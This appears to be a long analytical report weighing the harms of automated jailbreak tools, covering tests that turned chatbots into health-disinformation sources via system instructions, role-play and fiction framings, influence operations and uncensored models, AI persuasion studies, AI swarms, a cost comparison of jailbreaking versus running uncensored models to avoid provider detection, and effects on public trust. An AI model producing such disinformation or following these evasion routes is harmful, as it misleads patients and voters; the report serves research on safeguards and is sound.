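Health is a convenient subject for testing models because scientific consensus settles which claims are false. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tried to turn five general-purpose models into chatbots that mislead patients. They used system-level instructions, the standing instructions a business gives a model when building a product on it, to tell each model to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They then asked each chatbot ten questions, twice.

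Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them 8 of 20 times. The chatbots claimed, for example, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) adds that the answers came with fake citations attributed to real medical journals.

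The instructions openly asked for wrong answers, and four of these models complied 100% of the time, so an automated jailbreak tool could not have raised the success rate for them. Claude's safeguards made a difference, but someone who wanted a health chatbot that gave false answers could have chosen another model.

Most of the same researchers ran a different test in late November 2025, repeating one from 2023. One of them entered 90 requests for health disinformation into each of six consumer chatbots. A third of the requests were direct, a third asked the model to play a character, and a third presented the falsehood as fiction. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented a false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

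| Chatbot and model | Direct requests (of 30) | Playing a character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with nearly all the requests that used a simple disguise, so a tester who tried only direct requests would have thought it as safe as Claude. Safeguards can also get worse over time. Copilot refused every direct request in 2023 but complied with almost half in 2025.

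ChatGPT and Claude refused all 90 requests, but this does not show how well they would resist a determined attacker. The researchers submitted each request on a fixed list once, whereas an automated tool would reword a request after every refusal. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* suggests that persistence helps. Its researchers made up to four consecutive attempts to get medical disinformation with supporting references. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 complied with nearly every request. Even the most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, complied with 35 of 50.

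A jailbreak tool might therefore get health disinformation out of ChatGPT or Claude, but it would add little. In late 2025 its user could get the same material from free, mainstream chatbots (Grok, Copilot or Meta AI), often just by asking, so the third claim is weak for this kind of text.

Political propaganda is even harder to block because much of it is opinion, selective emphasis or commentary on recent events, which people also request for legitimate reasons. A model that refused to write one-sided political comments would also refuse many honest campaigners.

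### How influence operators get their text

OpenAI regularly describes the influence operations it finds among its users, and the operators mostly got their text through ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several cases from the months before February. In one, which OpenAI named Trolling Stone, users in several countries defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They asked ChatGPT for short news articles, translations and batches of comments. In another, No Bell, a user probably in Russia asked for articles on African politics, many of which appeared under the name of an academic who seems not to exist.

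ChatGPT helped with some requests that looked suspicious. The No Bell user wanted text that would pass for a human journalist's, and members of a different Russian group told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. ChatGPT also helped a group from China that wanted large batches of comments, some of which spread anti-Jewish tropes.

In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for the group behind the data-centre posts.

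OpenAI reports no jailbreaks in any of these operations. The company can see only its own users, and it has more reason to publicise a refusal than a bypass. Still, its detailed reports on how operators worked show that they rarely met a safeguard and that they got around refusals without jailbreaks. As with cybercrime, no public evidence supports the second claim, that malicious people obtain and use automated jailbreak tools.

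Operators who meet resistance tend to switch models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed in 2024 returned and made videos with other companies' tools. The Chinese police user described teams that ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen operators do the same when its safeguards or bans hinder them too much. After Anthropic cut off a surveillance project in Mali, for example, the government ran the system locally on other models.

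Groups that spread disinformation sometimes put convenience ahead of secrecy. The Chinese groups that attacked American technology policy used ChatGPT, although they had to disguise their location to reach it and could have used a Chinese model at home. OpenAI says it does not know why they chose an American product.

#### CopyCop's uncensored models

CopyCop has gone further than most disinformation networks by setting up its own uncensored models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow who has support from a Russian think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers that run the models. The network created at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, including fake local newspapers and a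 fake fact-checking organisation that publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

Recorded Future identified two likely models, both uncensored versions of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. The evidence includes Dougan's own remarks, a program visible in a television interview, and text that the model left in published articles. Dougan had complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news, and had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train them on.

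Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators struggled to get cleanly formatted articles after the switch. One article published in February 2025 opened with a statement that the model could not visit websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. Another ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". These mistakes embarrassed the network and helped researchers identify the model it was using, but did not stop it from expanding.

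### The audiences they reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in category 1 stays on one platform and does not spread. An operation in category 3 has spread to several communities on several platforms, and in category 4 its material has reached mainstream media.

| Operation | Use of ChatGPT | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Articles, translations and comments | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers, and some regional news sites | Low 4 |
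| No Bell | Articles and posts | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, and African news sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | Batches of posts for Rybar, a Russian network | Between 57 and more than 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology | Comments and images | Little or no engagement | 1 |

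In the Fish Food case, a user generated seven posts with a single request, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers drew more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers drew 57. Since the same model wrote both posts in the same batch, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably explains the difference in views.

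The campaign against Takaichi shows that a large operation can still fail to reach an audience. By late November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Across its wider work, the user's unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The user reported 300 operators in one province alone, so the unit did not lack people to write posts.

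AI-written text may have helped most where operators placed articles in real news outlets. Both operations in category 4 did this, and OpenAI found 53 articles online under the fake academic's name. An editor who needs articles may accept a fluent one from a stranger, which gives the operator an audience that fake accounts rarely attract. However, these were ordinary political articles, and ChatGPT wrote them without a jailbreak.

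Disinformation campaigns can easily copy real scholarship instead of generating fluent text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank with a website full of research. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name.

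CopyCop has had more success, but with targeted stories rather than its mass-produced articles. By June 2024 the AI-generated articles had received almost no amplification on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. They serve mainly to make fake newspapers look real. The network then publishes a forged document, a deepfake video or an interview with an invented whistleblower on some of the sites, and friendly influencers spread it. By 2025 these targeted stories regularly drew high engagement from real users, and some had entered mainstream political debate. That year, however, only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media.

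Audience size is a poor measure of harm when the target is one person. The Chinese police user described operators who spread a fake obituary of a dissident, set up accounts impersonating another, and filed thousands of false complaints to get critics banned. According to the user's reports, some targets lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm all of this but found traces of several such campaigns online. Safeguards are also most likely to block requests for harassment, so a jailbreak could be more useful here than in mass propaganda. However, the fake obituary spread in 2023, and most of the other tactics depended more on accounts and persistence than on clever text.

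These cases offer little support for the fourth claim, that misuse turns into harm at scale, as applied to mass persuasion. The main exception is CopyCop, whose success depends on forgeries and a network of influencers.

### How persuasive AI is

Small audiences would matter less if AI could reliably change the minds of the people it reached. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side, and the statements covered 707 issues.

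On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was also more persuasive than a written message. For GPT-4o, it was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

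Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most persuasive strategy. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average. The factual claims did not need to be true, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. But when the researchers instructed a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

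This weakens the case for jailbreaking a model to get better propaganda. A propagandist gains persuasive power by asking for a lot of information in support of a position, and mainstream models accept such requests. A jailbreak would matter only if the model refused to defend the position.

Open-weight models can be persuasive too. The researchers had a Llama model with eight billion parameters write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems outside any developer's safeguards. This somewhat underestimates the resources needed, because the model choosing the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the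 researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations.

#### AI against expert persuaders

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

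Speed and volume explain most of this advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

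When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election if the AI reached enough voters shortly before the vote, with less time for the effect to fade.

The difficulty is reaching people. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes, and few people give a stranger's political messages that much attention. The researchers also note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does. A propagandist would therefore usually gain more from a popular account than from a better model. The most popular Fish Food post drew more than 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, while the most persuasive AI in the 2025 experiments was only about 1.7 times as effective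 as the average one.

### Fleets of AI-run accounts

The operations exposed so far relied on people to run the accounts, but software could take over much of that work. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that this would change the nature of the threat. They describe swarms of AI agents that coordinate with one another, join online communities and adapt to how people there behave. Each account could have its own personality and history, unlike older bots that posted identical messages.

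According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is "synthetic consensus", a false impression of widespread agreement. This can shift people's views because they judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. Someone who only scrolled past 30 apparently independent comments from a swarm might conclude that most people agreed with the comments, even if no single one was persuasive.

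Swarms would also remove the constraint of human labour. Instructions in the Trolling Stone operation required each fake account to post 20 times a day, which takes a lot of work if the accounts are to seem like different people. Operators are already interested in automating this work. One of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage posts across several platforms, and had a plan for building trustworthy everyday personas that would last.

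The difficulty of reaching real people could still limit a swarm. Its accounts would need to survive the platforms' checks and appear where people would see them, and a thousand accounts with no followers may talk mostly to each other. Even when each account seems genuine, platforms can look for statistically unlikely agreement among them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves. They are less hopeful that people will learn to dismiss arguments from AI, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

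The failed operations of 2025 and 2026 are only partial evidence against swarms, since most of them used AI as a writing assistant and ran their accounts clumsily. The disagreement is about whether AI-run accounts can earn real followers over months without the platforms noticing.

Even if swarms prove dangerous, jailbreaks may contribute little. Most of a swarm's posts would be harmless on their own, so a mainstream model would write them on request. A swarm on a hosted model would also send the provider a large stream of related requests, which gives its operator a strong reason to use an open-weight model. Better open-weight models could therefore help swarms much more than better jailbreak tools would.

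### One campaign with two models

CopyCop had uploaded 19,000 articles by March 2024. If a propagandist wants that many articles and mainstream models refuse to write them, they can jailbreak a hosted model or run an uncensored one.

If the hosted model costs three cents an article, the total would be roughly $570. Finding a jailbreak might add $330, the cost of the Boundary Point search against Anthropic's classifiers, although that figure leaves out the expertise and the exemption from bans. If the uncensored model runs on a server rented at $3 an hour, the price that the hacking-forum seller Trim quoted, and produces one article every 20 seconds, the work would take about 106 hours and cost about $320.

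| | Jailbroken hosted model | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | About $900 | About $320 |
| Quality | Usually better, less whatever the jailbreak costs in performance | Adequate for rewriting news, but small models make revealing mistakes |
| Risk that the provider detects it | High, because the provider can see the requests and the failed jailbreaks | None, because no provider is involved |
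| Risk that outsiders detect it | From websites, accounts and payments | The same, plus any mistakes the model leaves in the text |
| Risk of interruption | The provider can close the account or fix the jailbreak | Nobody can withdraw the model |

The cost difference is trivial for a serious operation. A Fish Food user drafted a proposal for election interference in Africa with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, and the $580 saved by using the uncensored model is less than 0.1% of that. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, staff and distribution would still cost far more than generating text.

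The hosted model writes better text, but quality matters less for articles that few people read closely. CopyCop kept expanding despite its models' mistakes. Quality would matter more for live conversations, where a confused reply could expose the deception, or for articles that have to get past an editor.

The risk of detection is the strongest reason for disinformation operators to avoid hosted models. In its investigation of the fake think tank, OpenAI started with a few AI-generated posts and uncovered the website, the Telegram channels and the Russian operators behind them. The Chinese police user revealed far more by asking ChatGPT to edit internal reports. A jailbreak might get such users the text they wanted, but the provider would still have a record of their requests.

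An uncensored model is therefore the better choice for most text that mainstream models refuse to write, and ordinary requests are enough for text they don't refuse. Jailbreaking a hosted model is mainly useful for content that is forbidden but must also be high quality, such as long conversations meant to torment a particular dissident. As open-weight models improve, there will be less need for jailbreaks, and fewer of the mistakes that have helped researchers recognise CopyCop's articles.

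## Public trust in AI

Automated jailbreak tools could do harm even if no criminal or propagandist ever used one. If people keep hearing that researchers have broken another model's safeguards, they may stop trusting AI, including systems that would help them. This argument depends on people hearing about successful jailbreaks, the news lowering their trust, and the lower trust being harmful. It counts against automated tools in particular only if those tools lead to more bad news than jailbreaking by hand would.

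"Trust in AI" can mean trust in an AI product, such as acting on a chatbot's answers, or trust in the companies that build AI and the regulators that oversee them. It can also mean trust in information generally, such as assuming that a news photo or a stranger's post is what it seems. A person can have one kind of trust without the others. For example, someone can use ChatGPT every day and distrust OpenAI. Doubt about information also doesn't depend on using AI, since someone who has never opened a chatbot may doubt every video online.

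### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has argued that the goal should be to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, not to increase trust overall. She argues that this requires evidence of trustworthiness, which she judges by competence, honesty and reliability in the task at hand.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust in an AI system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so the trust would fall if the system became less trustworthy. A user who trusts a chatbot for its confident tone has unwarranted trust, because the tone would stay the same if the answers became less accurate.

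They also tie trust to a particular promise. A jailbreak is direct evidence about the promise that a model will refuse harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about whether the model gives honest users accurate answers.

### Levels and trends

A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. A Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries the same year found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with medians of 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

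Trust in companies is lower, at least among Americans. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of US adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

These trends cannot show whether jailbreaks affect trust, because many other things changed at the same time. For example, trust fell especially steeply among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, while the share of that group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear for their careers could explain the fall at least as well as news about jailbreaks. Trust in businesses also improved between 2023 and 2025, when several jailbreak tools were already public, though it might have improved faster without them. The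 question is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of jailbreaks, because most businesses that use AI do not build models or safeguards.

An experiment could separate the causes by randomly choosing who reads about a jailbreak. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) used this design for good news about AI in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. They gave 744 Americans excerpts from articles about AI advances and 747 others excerpts about non-AI advances on the same topics.

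### From one failure to all AI

There appears to be no survey of how many people have heard of jailbreaks. People who have tried one are not typical users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports on 168 men and 60 women who had jailbroken a chatbot, and they rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly than other users did. The subject probably reached a much wider audience in June 2026, when a jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a popular product, so widespread awareness of jailbreaks is plausible.

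No published experiment seems to have tested how reports of jailbreaks change public trust. The closest evidence comes from *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), in which 92 people tried to jailbreak language models. In open comments afterwards, 33 expressed astonishment that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated, eight said they trusted such models less, and 53 called for stronger security and regulation. The study did not measure trust before and after, so some participants may have lost trust without mentioning it. Jailbreaking a model is also likely to make a stronger impression than reading about a jailbreak in the news.

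#### Experiments on other failures

Studies of ordinary AI failures suggest that people generalise from one system's failure to other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was again about half a point in a representative US sample and among people with a background in technology.

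Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by showing that people see algorithms as much more similar to one another than humans are. The effect did not depend on how much participants knew about AI, but it disappeared when the researchers told them that the algorithms had little in common. The experiments with news articles show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Because every group read about a failure, the experiments cannot show how much trust a reader loses.

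Moral judgements spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal. When Ezal deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, those who believed it was an AI thought worse of AIs in general, while those who believed it was human did not think worse of humans in general. The study measured moral judgement, not trust. Ezal also chose to do wrong, whereas in a jailbreak a user pushes the model into misbehaving, so people may blame the user instead.

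*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four further experiments and links the effect to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from errors. If that is right, a developer might lose less trust by announcing a jailbreak together with its fix than by announcing the jailbreak alone.

*When Algorithms Go Bad* (Journal of Marketing, 2021) reports that consumers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. This is compatible with evidence that people judge machines more harshly, because that evidence concerns expectations of similar systems rather than blame for the company. A jailbreak might therefore do more damage to trust in AI products generally than to the reputation of the company whose model failed.

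#### Less trust, same behaviour

Lower trust may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11), but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A label stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no noticeable effect on trust or behaviour.

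The second premise is therefore likely true in a weak form. News of a jailbreak probably makes some people trust AI a little less, and some of that distrust probably spreads to other systems. It is much less certain that such news makes many people stop using AI systems.

### Doubt about genuine information

Fakes can make people doubt things that are real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gets by using this doubt to dismiss true evidence as fake. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains the theory that the more people learn about realistic deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio), the more believable false claims that a genuine recording is a deepfake become.

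*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

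Both versions of the lie worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average in the experiments that compared them with silence. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read the claim that the story was fake. The lie even won over some supporters of the opposing party.

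Calling a video a deepfake raised support for the politician in only one of four comparisons, by 0.14 standard deviations. This happened in November 2022, just after an election, when the politician blamed opponents. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown by then, with the share of participants who said they had never heard of them falling from 22% in February 2021 to 8%. Generated video has improved greatly since, so the reassuring result for video may no longer hold.

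The effect on belief was less consistent than the effect on support. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of people believed the politician had made the remark when the politician did not respond, compared with 35–36% when the politician called it fake. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but they reduced it by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right.

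An ordinary denial that did not mention fake news gained about as much support as a claim of misinformation, and the small difference could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than the benefit liars have always gained from denial. Its connection to jailbreak tools is also remote. A politician who calls a recording fake needs an audience that believes fakes are easy to make, and freely available video generators are enough to create that belief. Jailbreak tools would strengthen it only if people thought that good fakes required a jailbreak.

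#### Warnings that spread doubt

Alarming news about AI can lower trust in journalism even when it contains no disinformation. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected frightening news about generative AI to send people back to professional journalism. In June 2023 they showed 658 Dutch adults one of six articles. On a seven-point scale, people who read an alarmist article about AI's potential for disinformation scored 0.44 points lower on trust in journalism than people who read an unrelated article. An article that stressed what society stood to lose lowered trust by 0.35 points. Neutral, optimistic and balanced articles about AI had no significant effect.

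In the study by Dobber and colleagues, the frightened readers were no less certain than others about which of four news pictures were real, but they had less trust in journalists, whose job includes checking facts. Dobber and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which a warning about deepfakes made people distrust real videos as well as manipulated ones, and a general warning about misinformation made them more sceptical of accurate news.

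Explaining AI and false claims to people seems to damage trust less than alarming them. A review cited by Dobber and colleagues found that teaching people about specific false claims made them better at telling true from false and led them to give true information more credit. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults thought an article less accurate if its label said AI had helped to write it, but the drop was smaller among people first reminded that AI writes text. Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* reports that even people with little trust in news trusted an outlet more after seeing one example of its educational material about AI. Trusting News promotes this kind of material, so it has a stake in the result.

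If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a story that details which safeguard failed, against whom and what happened next may reduce trust in information only a little. Covering the same jailbreak as a sign that AI is out of control may reduce it more.

### When distrust is correct

The main objection to the trust argument is to its third premise: if a safeguard is weak, people are right to stop trusting it, and the lost trust should be blamed on the flaw rather than on the person who found it. Suppose a school picks a chatbot because its developer promises that it will refuse to discuss methods of self-harm. If a red team shows that pupils can easily get around the refusals, the school is better off than when it relied on the promise, because it can choose another product or supervise pupils' use of this one.

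Defenders of the argument can reply that people rarely limit their distrust to the flawed product, so an accurate report about it can leave them with false beliefs about other systems. A patient who reads about a jailbroken chatbot might refuse software that reliably helps doctors read scans. Longoni and colleagues found that when distrust spreads from one algorithm to another, people can become less inclined to apply for public services.

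How serious this is depends on how far people generalise. Distrusting the safeguards of other chatbots after one jailbreak is mostly reasonable, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. But some safeguards are much harder to break than others, so treating all chatbots as equally weak would be a mistake. Extending the distrust to software that reads scans would be a bigger mistake, because that software does not answer open-ended requests and has no refusals to bypass. Reports that explain these differences should help, as explanation did in the experiment where participants learned that the algorithms had little in common.

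The third premise therefore holds only for distrust that spreads to systems without the flaw, because trust in the flawed systems was already unwarranted.

### Red teaming as reassurance

Testing can also create unearned trust. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of generative AI, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour became public in only half the cases, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had fixed the problems. They warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", and that presenting it as an answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater".

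A developer may have fixed the problem before releasing a model, so a release does not prove that the testing was for show. The exercises also found failures that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Reporting has since improved, and developers now publish some of the jailbreaks that outside testers found before a launch. But developers can say "we red-teamed this model" after very different amounts of work. Testers on two of the projects worked for six or seven months, while paid members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task and tended to return to topics that quickly produced harmful answers.

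Who does the testing also matters. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team often has no power to block one. Singh and colleagues, who observed three public red-teaming events, found that the public could test only finished systems and had no say in how companies built them. Such events can look like public oversight without giving the public any control. They can still teach participants how models fail, which helps them judge when to trust one.

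Automated tools make it easier to publish impressive but misleading safety results. A company can run half a million attacks overnight, but if they are all variations on a few ideas, they reveal little about what a determined attacker would find. Anthropic disclosed that outside experts had broken a version of its classifiers that bug bounty participants could not. Publishing only the bounty result would have given a false impression of how secure the classifiers were.

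It is unclear how much public claims of red teaming reassure people. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research on certificates and labels for AI. Some of the studies found no effect on trust, while others suggest that labels raise trust in systems that are not very trustworthy but not in those that are. If the same is true of red teaming, claims about it would persuade people most when they have the least reason to believe them. Such trust may also not last. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which studied labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile once some were wrong.

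### Two firms with the same flaw

Suppose firms A and B sell chatbots with the same flaw in their safeguards. Both firms find the flaw with an automated tool, but only A publishes it. The chatbots are equally trustworthy in this respect, and A has been more honest.

Developers that disclose security flaws may nevertheless lose public trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found in a study of 40 news readers that a detailed account of how journalists had used AI lowered trust, while a one-line notice did not. Both made readers check sources more often. These studies concern disclosure of AI use rather than security flaws, but they suggest that openness can reduce trust.

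Whether that loss is a harm depends on what one counts. The table below gives invented scores, out of 100, for how much people trust each chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Firm C does not have the flaw and deserves more trust than the others.

| | Trust deserved | Trust before A publishes | Trust after, if people blame only A | Trust after, if people blame all chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
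| Firm B | 60 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Firm C | 80 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Total gap between trust and trust deserved | | 35 | 20 | 20 |

By O'Neill's standard, the outcomes in the last two columns are equally good, and both are better than the original situation. Counting only lost trust would make the last column seem three times as bad as the one before it, since people lose 45 points of trust instead of 15. When people blame all chatbots, they are unfair to C but happen to be right about B.

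This result depends on how common the flaw is, because generalising from one failure does more damage when most other systems are sound. If there were a second firm like C, the total gap would start at 40. Publication would reduce it to 25 if people blamed only A, but if they blamed every chatbot the gap would still be 40, and their trust would be no more accurate overall.

B's silence also does harm that the table does not show. Its customers continue to rely on a safeguard that does not work, and an attacker may find the flaw anyway. If B profits from keeping quiet, other firms have a reason to do the same, and confidentiality agreements can help them by preventing outside testers from disclosing flaws.

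A firm that hides a flaw in its safeguards is gambling that nobody will expose it. Suppose the firm would lose 15 points of public trust by publishing the flaw, but 45 points if it hid the flaw and someone exposed it, because the public would then learn about both the flaw and the concealment. Hiding the flaw would lose less trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 15/45, or one in three. No study has measured these losses for jailbreaks, but O'Neill's view that deception damages trust more than secrecy does makes it plausible that a firm would lose more trust from exposed concealment than from publishing the flaw. Independent researchers with automated tools raise the chance of exposure, so they give firms a reason to be honest about their safeguards even when honesty lowers trust.

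## What other dual-use research shows

No documented crime appears to have involved an automated jailbreak tool, so nobody can yet measure directly whether such tools do more harm than good. Other dual-use research has a longer record. Security professionals have published hacking tools and working attacks for decades, and biologists have argued over whether to publish experiments on dangerous viruses. These cases help most in judging the second claim, that malicious people obtain and use the tools, and the fifth, that the defensive benefit does not outweigh the harm.

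### Hacking tools made for defenders

Penetration testers break into clients' computers with permission, much as red teamers attack AI models, and they have built software for the job. Metasploit, released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws. It includes Meterpreter, a program for controlling a computer after a break-in. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to show that Windows stored passwords unsafely. It extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers, and Microsoft added protections to later versions of Windows. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from the security company Fortra, lets testers imitate an intruder inside a network.

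Criminals use these tools too. In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker's notes describe using Meterpreter and Mimikatz to steal passwords once inside, and at several organisations the attacker took the network's entire database of credentials. Even with professional tools, the attacker was not an expert. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and most attempts against patched systems failed. AWS also notes that finding such tools on a network does not prove a crime, because penetration testers use them routinely.

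Cobalt Strike has the best-documented history of misuse. Criminals mostly run cracked copies of old versions. The UK's National Crime Agency reports that investigators found illegal copies in cases involving Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, which are among the best-known ransomware and malware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a legal and technical campaign against these copies, run with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations.

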